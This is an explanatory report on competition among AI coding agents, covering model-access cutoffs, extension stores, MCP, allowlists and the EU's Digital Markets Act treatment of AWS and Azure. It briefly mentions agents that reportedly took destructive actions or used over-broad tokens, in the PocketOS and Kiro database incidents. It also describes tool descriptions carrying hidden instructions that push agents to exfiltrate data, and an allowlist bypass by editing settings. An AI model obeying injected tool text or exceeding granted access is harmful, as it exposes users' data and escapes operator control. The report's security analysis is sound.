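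A commenter on Slashdot (2025) suggested that the forks' developers go back to the last working version of the extension and maintain it themselves. They could not have done this with the whole extension, because outsiders have no right to modify or redistribute its closed components. Microsoft says it opens the source code of its extensions whenever possible, but that some rely on proprietary code or belong to parts of the company with a different business model.

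Microsoft paid for those components and had no obvious duty to give them to competitors. It also had a commercial reason to withhold them, since it sells Copilot and was bringing Copilot's agent mode to all VS Code users that month. Microsoft probably did not write the clause with Cursor in mind, because the clause is older than Cursor's success and VSCodium's users lost the extension too. Competition between VS Code and Cursor is more likely to have influenced the decision to start enforcing the clause in 2025.

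Cursor replaced Microsoft's extensions with its own versions, built from open-source tools. A well-funded company can do that in a few months, but it is much harder for the volunteers behind VSCodium.

### The burdens of an independent extension store

In mid-2025, Cursor also moved the rest of its extension catalogue to Open VSX, a public store that any editor may use. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, runs the store. Publishing there is free, but a participant in the *Compliance* thread who had helped set it up noted that each author has to sign up and publish separately. If an author never does, people who use forks have to find a substitute or trust a copy that someone else uploaded.

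Missing extensions can also create a security problem. Forks inherit a list of recommended extensions from VS Code, and some of those existed only in Microsoft's store. In January 2026, the security firm Koi reported that an attacker could have registered the missing names on Open VSX and waited for the editors to recommend a malicious extension. Koi claimed some of the names and uploaded harmless placeholders. Hundreds of developers installed one of them.

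Koi had found a worse flaw in 2025. Open VSX ran a nightly job that built and published some extensions on behalf of their developers. The job's token could publish a new version of any extension in the store, which, as with the token that the PocketOS agent found, was far more access than the task required. The job also ran code that came with the extensions it was building, so malicious code in one extension could have stolen the token and used it to replace all the others. The foundation fixed the flaw before Koi described it publicly.

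That October, attackers used Open VSX to spread malware known as GlassWorm, which stole developers' credentials, including those for publishing more extensions. The foundation removed the infected extensions and revoked leaked tokens. In early 2026, it began to introduce checks before publication. Previously, it had relied mostly on investigating reports after extensions were published.

Microsoft's store has also had malicious extensions, but Microsoft can pay for security staff out of its other businesses. The Eclipse Foundation relies on members, sponsors and donated hosting, while commercial editors with large numbers of users download extensions from its Open VSX store for free. In September 2025, the foundation and the operators of several other public software stores complained in a joint statement that a few organisations carry most of the cost of such services and that many heavy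 commercial users contribute little. Cursor's move to Open VSX reduced its dependence on a competitor but made it dependent on an organisation with far less money.

### Windsurf's loss of Claude

Users of AI editors usually pay the editor's maker, which buys model access from suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Many editors also let customers use their own API key, a password for a separate account with the model supplier. The customer then pays the supplier for each use.

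In June 2025, Windsurf announced that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf had less than five days' notice. It had already gone without direct access to Claude 4 at launch, although Cursor, Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin all seemed to have it on the first day, The American Bazaar (2025) reported. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API keys.

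Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic had limited computing capacity and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

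The shortage of capacity explains why Anthropic had to turn some customers away, but not why it chose Windsurf. Kaplan's first reason is enough to explain that choice, since few companies want to supply a direct competitor and Anthropic had launched its own agent, Claude Code, in February. However, Windsurf was still independent. OpenAI's purchase collapsed in July, when Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his staff, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access to Claude. Because of the planned sale to OpenAI, Windsurf's customers had gone without some of the most popular coding models, or paid for them separately, for more than a month.

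### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

Anthropic's later restrictions affected individual subscribers. A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly price, while the API charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so a subscription can be much cheaper for someone who runs an agent all day. Some third-party developers therefore let people sign in to their tools with a Claude subscription instead of an API key. These tools are often called harnesses because they run the model through the many steps of a task.

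On 9 January 2026, Anthropic blocked subscription logins in outside tools without announcing it, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* explains that tools such as OpenCode had sent Anthropic's servers false identifying information so their requests appeared to come from Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic mainly cited the technical instability these tools caused.

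In April, Anthropic cited financial reasons when it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools, starting with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, which one of them posted in *Tell HN*, that they could keep using such tools with their Claude accounts if they paid separately for that usage. Subscriptions would still cover Claude Code and Anthropic's other products. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the demand unsustainable and gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

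Anthropic partly relented in May by bringing outside tools back to its paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit that limits how much subscribers can use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI used the dispute to promote Codex to heavy users. In February, Google had restricted some of its subscribers for accessing Gemini through OpenClaw.

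Anthropic's explanation is credible. Agents that work around the clock can use far more computing power than a fixed price covers, and Anthropic can tune Claude Code, but not other companies' tools, to use its servers efficiently. But if server load were the only concern, Anthropic could cap each subscriber's total use and let them choose the tool. A separate credit for outside tools also makes Claude Code the cheapest way to use a subscription heavily. The programmer George Hotz warned in January that the block would drive people to "other model providers" instead of back to Claude Code.

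### Cursor after the SpaceX purchase

Cursor later faced a problem similar to Windsurf's. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for shares worth $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so OpenAI and Anthropic were now supplying a company owned by a rival. Cursor (2026) told its customers that access to SpaceX's computing power would bring them more capable models at lower cost.

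Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, giving Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not provide any new models before then, including Astra, its next major release.

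OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), the admission concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A company that supplies models to an editor risks distillation if the editor's owner also develops models.

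The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that OpenAI would also benefit commercially, because removing a leading alternative for using its models would strengthen Codex. Distrust and commercial interest may both have played a part. OpenAI still had a better case for distrust than Anthropic did a year earlier, because it pointed to past violations, whereas Kaplan had not accused Windsurf of breaking any rule.

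Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic stayed in Cursor and promised more computing capacity for Claude there. State of AI argues that Anthropic had better grounds than OpenAI to leave. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building products that compete with its own, and in January it had cut off xAI's engineers, who were using Claude through Cursor. Anthropic did not explain why it stayed. State of AI suggests that it wanted the revenue, since Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, and that it could not easily quarrel with SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of SpaceX's computing capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

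These explanations are guesses, but they fit Anthropic's conduct better than a general rule against supplying competitors. Windsurf lost most of its access over a rumoured sale to a rival, while Cursor kept its access after it was sold to a rival that was also an important supplier to Anthropic.

The cutoff never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement has stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies, but did not describe the protections or the progress.

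By then Cursor was called Grok Build, the name SpaceX had given it on 30 November. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, notes that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice. The editor still offers models from Anthropic and Google.

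Customers who did nothing kept the OpenAI models they already had but did not get Astra in the editor's standard selection until December. They had no say in the clause that allowed this, and most had probably never heard of it. State of AI advises companies to ask their software vendors which suppliers can cancel after a change of ownership, how much notice those suppliers must give, and which models the vendor has promised to provide.

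European law offers little help here. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

### How MCP connects an agent to a service

Rival companies have cooperated most on connecting agents to outside tools. Before Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, agent makers generally had to write a separate connector for each service, so ten agents and 20 services could require 200 connectors. With MCP as a shared standard, each agent maker writes one client and each service owner writes one server, for a total of 30 programs.

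Suppose the recipe company keeps its bug reports in a separate tracking service and the developer wants her agent to read them. The tracker's owner runs an MCP server on the internet. As the standard stood at the end of 2025, the connection worked like this:

1. The developer enters the server's address in her agent's settings.
2. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that handles MCP, contacts the server. The server requires authorisation, so the developer signs in to the tracker in her browser and approves the connection. The client receives a token.
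3. The client and the server agree on a version of the protocol and exchange lists of the optional features they support.
4. The client requests the available tools. The server sends back a name, a description and the required inputs for each one. One tool might search for bugs and another might close them.
5. The client passes these descriptions to the language model. When the developer asks about the newest bug, the model picks the search tool and fills in the inputs.
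6. The client may ask the developer for approval before it sends the request. The server checks what the token permits, searches the tracker and returns the result, which the client gives to the model.

MCP standardises the format of these messages, but the companies at each end control access. The tracker's owner chooses whether to run a server, which tools to offer and what a token permits. The agent's maker chooses when to ask for approval. A server can label a tool as destructive, but under the standard, clients should not rely on such labels unless they trust the server, because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes every bug report as harmless.

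The descriptions in step 4 are also a security risk, because the model reads them. Someone who controls a server can hide instructions in a description to try to make the agent send private data elsewhere. The standard makes it easier to connect an agent to dangerous services as well as useful ones.

### The Agentic AI Foundation and AGENTS.md

A standard that one company owns can become another source of dependence. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects. Anthropic founded the new body with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its backers included AWS, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said more than 10,000 public MCP servers were in use by then.

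The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical design. Competitors can now build on MCP with less fear that Anthropic will change the terms once they depend on it. Smaller companies have less reassurance, because many of the foundation's main backers sell agents, models or cloud services and can pay employees to work on the standard full time, which a startup with five engineers usually can't do.

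OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, the instruction file that researchers used in the compliance experiment on open-source projects. It is a plain text file with no required fields. The recipe company might use it to list its test commands and to tell agents never to edit the payment code. A large repository can have several AGENTS.md files, and an agent should follow the one closest to the code it is changing. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted the format by December 2025.

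Not every agent supported AGENTS.md. In early 2026, Claude Code still looked for CLAUDE.md, so a team that wanted one set of instructions for every agent had to add a line there that imported AGENTS.md. That takes a minute, but making different agents respond in the same way is harder. In the compliance experiment, agents that received the same kind of disclosure rule through AGENTS.md varied widely in how often they obeyed it. A company that moves all its instructions to a new agent can therefore still get different behaviour.

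### Registries and allowlists

Each MCP server an agent can reach may expose company data, so employers want to control which ones their staff use. They can do so with a registry, which is a catalogue of servers, or an allowlist, which names the servers staff may connect to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened a public registry in September 2025. Before listing a server, the project checks that the publisher controls the web domain or GitHub account in the server's name. This makes it difficult for a stranger to pose as the owner of that domain or account. The project does not assess whether servers are safe, and leaves that to companies that build more selective catalogues from the registry's entries. GitHub launched its own registry the same month.

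A catalogue controls access when the agent's software refuses to connect to anything outside it. An enterprise that uses Copilot can specify a registry and restrict its staff to the servers listed there. If the recipe company's administrator lists only the bug tracker, VS Code blocks a design firm's server when the developer tries to add it. Claude Code administrators can similarly specify permitted servers by name, address or the command that starts them.

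These controls work only in software that checks the list, so the administrator's list for Copilot has no effect if the developer installs a different agent. GitHub also warned in its documentation in late 2025 that Copilot compared only the names of servers, so a user could get around the restriction by editing a settings file. The tracker's token limits are more dependable because the tracker enforces them whichever agent sends the request.

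In these examples, the employer decides what is on the list. If the employer doesn't choose, the agent maker's own catalogue influences which services people find. Anthropic and OpenAI review servers before listing them in their directories, much as Apple reviews apps, although users can often add an unlisted server by entering its address. A small recipe-planning service could follow the MCP standard and still get few customers if the largest agent makers do not list it.

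Allowlists also make some defaults more important. When GitHub's October change turned on MCP in Copilot, administrators who had not chosen a registry had not decided which outside services their developers could connect.

### What a company can take to another agent

If the recipe company replaces Cursor with another coding agent, open standards save it some of the work:

| What the company has | What happens when it changes agents |
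|---|---|
| Connections | The same MCP servers work, though the new agent may need a different settings format |
| Instructions | AGENTS.md stays in the repository, but the new agent may follow it differently |
| Permissions | Staff authorise each connection again, and the administrator sets new rules for commands and files |
| Audit records | Past records keep the old vendor's format, and searches and alerts need rewriting |
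| Security policies | The administrator rebuilds allowlists and approval rules with the new vendor's controls |
| Prices and model access | The company signs a new contract, which may cover different models or limit outside tools |

It is reasonable that the company has to authorise its connections again, because a developer who let Cursor read the bug tracker may not trust another vendor equally. A shared format for allowlists would be less risky than carrying over those authorisations, since it would transfer only the administrator's decisions about which servers are acceptable. But a vendor that already has many large customers would gain little by making those decisions easy to move.

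Cursor's dispute with OpenAI is the best evidence that open standards can reduce lock-in, though some supporters go further and claim that they end it. Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and customers could pick Claude, Gemini or Grok from the same menu. He had an interest in playing down the loss, and he gave no breakdown that outsiders could check. Even so, the loss would have done far more harm to an editor that worked with only one supplier's models. Having several suppliers protected Cursor. Shared technical formats make that easier, but no standard obliged any of the suppliers to keep selling.

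The history of VS Code is evidence against the stronger claim. Microsoft gave away the code for an entire editor, which made it inexpensive to start a rival, and competitors were free to build businesses on it. But the open code did not guarantee access to the extension store or to some of the most useful extensions, which Microsoft still controlled. Microsoft could enforce its restrictions on them even after the forks had millions of users.

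MCP may divide control in a similar way. It makes agents easier to replace, which helps customers bargain with agent makers. It does much less to help customers leave the bug tracker, GitHub or AWS, because their data, tokens and security rules stay there. The owners of those services could gain influence over agent makers, since they can refuse one agent knowing that their customers can easily connect another.

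How hard it is for a company to switch coding agents depends more on how it uses its current agent than on whether that agent supports MCP. A developer who works alone with two connections and one instruction file could probably switch in an afternoon. A bank that has written hundreds of approval rules and must keep years of audit records might need months, as it would to move its permission policies from one cloud to another.

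## The EU's designation of AWS and Azure as gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure, the two largest clouds in the EU market, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the conduct of very large online platforms. One reason was that leaving a cloud provider is difficult. Detailed permission policies can make it harder. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the companies have six months to comply, until 8 June 2027.

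### Designation below the thresholds

Under ordinary competition law, an authority usually acts after the fact and has to show that a company dominated a market and abused its position, which can take years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) instead sets out duties in advance. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, web browsers and cloud computing, but binds only the companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers.

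A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's market, run a core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position. The DMA presumes that a company meets these criteria if it passes certain thresholds. The company must have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running.

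AWS and Azure did not meet the gatekeeper thresholds, probably because of their user counts. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because they sell mainly through contracts with companies, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, one contract with a hospital might cover a handful of engineers or thousands of staff.

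The Commission can still designate a company below the thresholds if a market investigation finds that it meets the three underlying conditions. The investigators may consider the company's size, its advantages from data, how hard it is for customers to switch away from it, and whether it can use one business to strengthen another. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026, it told both companies that it provisionally thought they qualified. They could then examine its file and reply in writing. The Commission reached its final decisions three weeks after the DMA's 12-month target.

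### The reasons and the objections

The Commission found that many businesses need AWS or Azure to run their consumer services, and that the two have led the market for nearly two decades. It also found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to switch. Its announcement did not list them, but AWS's permission policies and audit log format would fit the description.

AI strengthened the case for designation. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The Commission also thought that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the extra cloud demand that AI creates. If the recipe company already has its data on AWS, for example, it will probably find it easier to run its agents there too.

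Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). A court challenge does not automatically suspend the duties, so Amazon has to prepare for June unless a judge orders otherwise. Kirkwood puts Google's share of the global market at 14%, compared with about 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, supports the designations but agrees with Microsoft that the Commission should investigate Google Cloud. It argues that Google's cloud business strengthens its hold on other markets, such as AI and search.

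ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, sees no clear rationale for the designation and argues that the DMA targets American companies while sparing European ones such as SAP and Spotify. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that neither cloud has the market share of more than 40% usually associated with dominance in EU competition law. It also argues that the DMA's user counts suit consumer platforms, not businesses that sell mainly to other businesses.

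This last argument supports both sides. If user counts are a poor measure of a cloud provider's importance, falling below the user thresholds is weak evidence that AWS and Azure are unimportant. But without a numerical test, other cloud providers cannot easily tell whether they might be designated next.

### Which duties apply to a cloud

Some of the DMA's duties apply to every service the Commission lists in a designation decision, while others apply only to particular kinds of service. The table covers the duties that could matter most to coding agents. The Act distinguishes between business users and end users. Business users use a platform to provide goods or services to others. End users are all other users, including companies that don't use it this way.

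| Duty | Does it cover AWS and Azure? | Possible effect on coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Do not make customers sign up for another core platform service (Article 5(8)) | Yes, but the other service must be listed or have enough users | Little, unless the agent itself qualifies as such a service |
| Do not use business users' private data to compete with them (6(2)) | Yes | Amazon could not use a rival agent maker's data on AWS to improve Kiro |
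| Do not favour your own products in rankings (6(5)) | Hardly, because it concerns search results and listings on services such as marketplaces | AWS could still recommend Kiro first in its own control panel |
| Do not restrict end users from switching between applications and services (6(6)) | Yes | AWS could not obstruct an end user who replaces Kiro with Claude Code |
| Let end users move their data, and give business users access to theirs (6(9) and 6(10)) | Yes | A customer could authorise an outside agent to collect its data continuously |
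| Let users easily change defaults that steer them to your products (6(3)) | No, only operating systems, virtual assistants and browsers | None |
| Offer fair and non-discriminatory terms of access (6(12)) | No, only app stores, search engines and social networks | None |
| Do not set disproportionate conditions for ending the service (6(13)) | Yes | A customer could leave AWS or Azure more easily |

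The rule against tying, or making customers take one product to get another, does not cover every product. Microsoft could not require Azure customers to join LinkedIn, because the Commission has listed both services. It has not listed Kiro, so Amazon could require AWS customers to subscribe to it without breaking this rule, unless Kiro counts as a core platform service and has enough users. Ordinary competition law might still forbid such a requirement.

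The rule on business users' data is more useful to agent makers. If a startup ran its coding agent on AWS and stored records of its users' corrections there, Amazon could not use those records to improve Kiro, including any that the startup's customers generated. An outsider would struggle to find out whether Amazon had broken the rule, but the Commission can demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms.

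The switching rule protects end users' ability to switch, so whether it helps a company depends on how the company uses the cloud. The recipe company is an end user if it uses AWS only for internal bookkeeping, but if it runs its public site on AWS, it is a business user and the rule may not help it. Kirkwood expects the switching rule to help unbundle software from the cloud and the portability rule to help end users change provider. However, many companies that want to leave AWS are business users, who have a right to access their data but not the same explicit right to move it.

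In practice, that difference may matter less than the fact that permission policies written for AWS would not work on Azure. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) says both data rules aim to make it easier to switch providers or use several at once. The recipe company could probably obtain its policies and its agents' logs under either rule, but the administrator would still have to rewrite the policies for Azure.

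The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) is harder to interpret. Its first sentence requires gatekeepers to give outside companies the same features that their own products use, but only on operating systems and virtual assistants. The second extends a similar right to business users and to rival providers of services offered "together with, or in support of" any core platform service. The wording does not settle whether a rival agent maker could demand the same access to AWS's features that Kiro has. The rival could argue that Kiro is such a service for AWS, while Amazon could reply that Kiro is a separate product or that the sentence concerns the features of devices.

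### The investigation into the rules themselves

The Commission opened a third investigation alongside those into AWS and Azure, to examine whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. EUbusiness' *EU launches probe into Amazon and Microsoft cloud computing services* (2025) lists the third investigation's subjects as barriers to interoperability between clouds, limits on business users' access to data, tying and bundling, and unbalanced contracts. The Commission planned meetings with experts on 1 July 2026 about interoperability, prices and other contract terms, according to its *Roundtables* (2026). The Commission will publish its final report by May 2027.

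In April 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to amend the DMA itself but that the cloud sector might need "targeted changes" to existing duties, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. The Open Markets Institute wants the duties on self-preferencing, discriminatory terms, bundling and interoperability changed before they apply to cloud services.

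The Commission could make several of these changes through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. Such an act could extend the tying rule to products that are not core platform services, which might include Kiro. It could also give business users a right that only end users now have, or apply to clouds the duty to offer fair terms of access, which app stores already have. An entirely new kind of duty would need new legislation. Even a delegated act could hardly take effect by 8 June if it had to wait for a report in May, so AWS and Azure will probably have to comply with the present rules first.

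Supporters see a particular need to act on bundling. *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes the campaign group ARTICLE 19 on cloud providers that bundle their clouds with popular software "at prices independent providers cannot match". It also quotes Christophe Carugati, a competition expert, who thinks the DMA is turning from a tool for specific competition problems into a political tool for building up European industry.

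### Whether the designation reaches GitHub or Copilot

The designation probably does not cover GitHub or Copilot, although Microsoft owns both. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for specific services, and the duties apply only to those services. In its December announcement, the Commission named AWS and Azure, but not GitHub or Copilot. Microsoft had earlier described its DMA duties as covering Windows and LinkedIn.

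In February 2024, the Commission decided not to list Bing, Edge or Microsoft's advertising service, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024). Microsoft remained a gatekeeper for its listed services but did not have to follow the DMA's rules for those three.

A lawyer could argue that GitHub is a cloud service in its own right, or that it is part of Azure. The first argument is plausible because the definition of cloud computing is broad and GitHub rents out computing power for workflows and agents, but the Commission would still have to list GitHub as an important gateway. The second argument is weaker because the DMA's rules for counting users treat services as distinct if people use them for different purposes, even when a company offers them together. The recipe developer uses GitHub to store and review code, while a company uses Azure to run software.

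GitHub's Copilot might instead qualify as a virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that processes requests or tasks and, based on them, provides access to other services. A coding agent that reads a written request and then calls a bug tracker arguably fits. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants or to investigate the need for a new category. The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants and agents immediately. If the Commission listed Copilot, Microsoft would have to make it easy to change default settings that steer users toward its other products. It would also have to give outside companies the same access its own services have to features controlled through Copilot.

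The Commission also says it will apply the DMA to AI features that gatekeepers build into listed services. AgentCore, which AWS runs as part of its cloud, is therefore more likely to fall under the December decision than Kiro, which developers can run on their own computers. Similarly, an agent that Microsoft built into Azure could be subject to rules that do not apply to GitHub's Copilot.

Listing GitHub under the DMA could change how Microsoft uses its customers' data. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to obtain consent before it uses personal data from a listed service in its separate services. GitHub trains Copilot's models on individual subscribers' data unless they opt out, and may share that data with Microsoft. If the Commission listed GitHub, Microsoft might need consent before using subscribers' personal data in a separate service. Users' responses to consent screens on other platforms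 suggest that this requirement would matter. According to the European Commission, more than 45% of end users at some gatekeepers refused to let the company combine their data, and in certain cases up to 90% refused.

### Three neighbouring laws

Customers and agent makers can look to three other EU laws, which do not depend on whether a company is a gatekeeper.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Dates |
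|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Cloud providers of almost any size | Remove obstacles to switching provider, and stop charging customers for it | Switching rules since September 2025, with charges ending in January 2027 |
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models, among others | Document the model and give information to companies that build on it | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |
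| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are exploiting | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 |

The Data Act weakens Microsoft's complaint about Google, because it also binds Google Cloud. It may also help GitHub's customers more than the DMA does, since it covers many kinds of online software as well as rented servers. But Kirkwood points out that the Act largely does not address the bundling of clouds with other products.

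Amazon uses the Data Act to argue against its designation. After the Commission announced its preliminary view in June, an AWS spokesperson said that the EU "already has comprehensive cloud regulation", according to CSIS. The think tank argues that following both the Data Act and the DMA will be difficult because national authorities enforce the former, the Commission enforces the latter, and the deadlines differ. It also sees a risk that sharing data between systems will conflict with privacy rules. It asks the Commission for joint guidance, which would be useful whether or not the designation survives in court. Different enforcers and deadlines make compliance more expensive, but they don't by themselves make it impossible. The possible conflict with privacy rules is more serious, because a provider can't resolve it by spending more on compliance.

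The AI Act affects coding agents mainly through the models they use. If a small agent maker builds on Claude, Anthropic must document the model and tell the agent maker enough about its abilities and limits to build on it responsibly. The Act's strictest rules for finished systems concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they will rarely apply to an agent that adds a like button to a website.

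The Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to the code an agent writes. Suppose the recipe company sells a phone app in the EU, and Copilot wrote the part that handles logins. Attackers find a flaw in it and use it to read customers' email addresses. As the app's manufacturer, the company has to meet the Act's requirements even though an agent wrote the code. It has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks. From December 2027, it will also have to show that it designed the app securely and handled vulnerabilities properly.

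GitHub's controls could help it meet them. A security scan might find the flaw before release, and the signed commit and session log would show when the flaw entered the code and who asked for the work. Branch rules would give the company evidence that someone had reviewed the code. AWS's audit log might show which data the attackers had reached.

None of this transfers responsibility to GitHub or AWS. A passed scan shows only that the tool found nothing, and a repository administrator may have switched the tool off. The platform can also change a control that the company has described in its compliance records, as AWS did when it retired the actions customers had used to block its MCP server. The company therefore needs to check regularly that each control still works and keep its own copies of important logs. Similarly, an agent maker that sells an installable code editor is responsible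 for the editor's security, even if the flaw came from an outside library.

### Openness and security

Requiring a platform to give outsiders access can make it less safe. Suppose Kiro has a special connection to AWS that lets it diagnose failing servers, and a rival agent maker asks for the same access. AWS refuses because a fault in the rival's agent could expose other customers' data. The refusal might protect those customers or protect Kiro from competition, and it could easily do both.

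Under the DMA's interoperability duty, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it duly justifies them. The same test applies to security measures against third-party apps on an operating system, such as Apple's checks on iPhone apps from other stores. The gatekeeper must show that the danger is real, that a milder measure would not prevent it, and that the protection justifies the burden on others. This test is close to the "least restrictive means" standard that Pattison and colleagues propose for agents generally.

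If AWS barred every outside agent from deleting databases but exempted its own agent, Kiro, it would probably fail this test. Outside agents do pose this danger, as PocketOS found, but Kiro was reportedly involved in a similar accident at AWS in December 2025. AWS could protect customers equally well by delaying every deletion, as Railway now does, or by requiring a person to approve it. AWS could much more easily defend a rule that every agent must use credentials that expire within an hour, because it limits the damage from a stolen credential, requires little work from agent makers and gives Kiro no advantage.

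Platforms have a good argument for more freedom than this. They know their systems better than rivals or regulators do, and one careless agent maker can endanger customers who never chose its product. During an attack, a platform may have to cut off access before it can prove that a milder measure would fail. Gatekeepers also face fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover, so they might grant access their engineers consider unsafe.

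Rivals can respond that the platform holds most of the evidence about the danger of giving them access and benefits from keeping them out. A startup might lose its customers while waiting for the Commission to reject a weak justification for refusing access. In many cases, narrow permissions and good logs would allow access without much risk. Whether the platform applies the same rules to its own agent is useful evidence of its motive, though not proof, because it may know much more about the safety of its own agent than about another company's. If so, it could publish the standard its agent meets and admit any other agent that meets it.

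The DMA does not repeat this security test in the duties that most clearly apply to clouds, which cover tying, business users' data, switching and portability. A gatekeeper can still rely on a separate requirement that its compliance measures respect EU cybersecurity and privacy laws. It can also ask the Commission for a public security exemption, which the Commission would review at least once a year. But "public security" usually refers to threats to society, so an ordinary risk to one company's product would probably not qualify.

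Portability is likely to raise the problem early, because it gives customers continuous access to their data and lets them authorise someone else to collect it. If the recipe company authorised an outside agent and an attacker took over that agent, the attacker could copy the company's records as they arrived. AWS would have good reason to verify the authorisation, limit it to the data the company had chosen and let the company revoke it at once. But the DMA forbids gatekeepers from making these rights unduly difficult to use, so AWS could not make the process so slow or complicated that customers gave up.

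AWS and Microsoft can ask the Commission to assess their plans for switching, portability and interoperability before the June deadline, though the Commission may decline. If it opens formal proceedings to specify what they must do, it has to publish a summary of the case and invite comments. Agent makers could then challenge a security claim before it became the basis for a rule, although the summary might leave out technical details that the gatekeeper considers confidential.

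## Amazon v. Perplexity and the American dispute over agents' access to platforms

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA, so disputes over agents' access have gone to court under an anti-hacking law. The courts have to decide whether a platform may forbid an agent that a user has authorised to act in her account. The leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns a shopping agent, but the same question arises when a developer gives a coding agent her GitHub token.

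### Amazon's attempts to keep Comet out

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. Suppose the recipe developer asks the Assistant to buy a cake tin from Amazon. Comet runs on her computer and uses her Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

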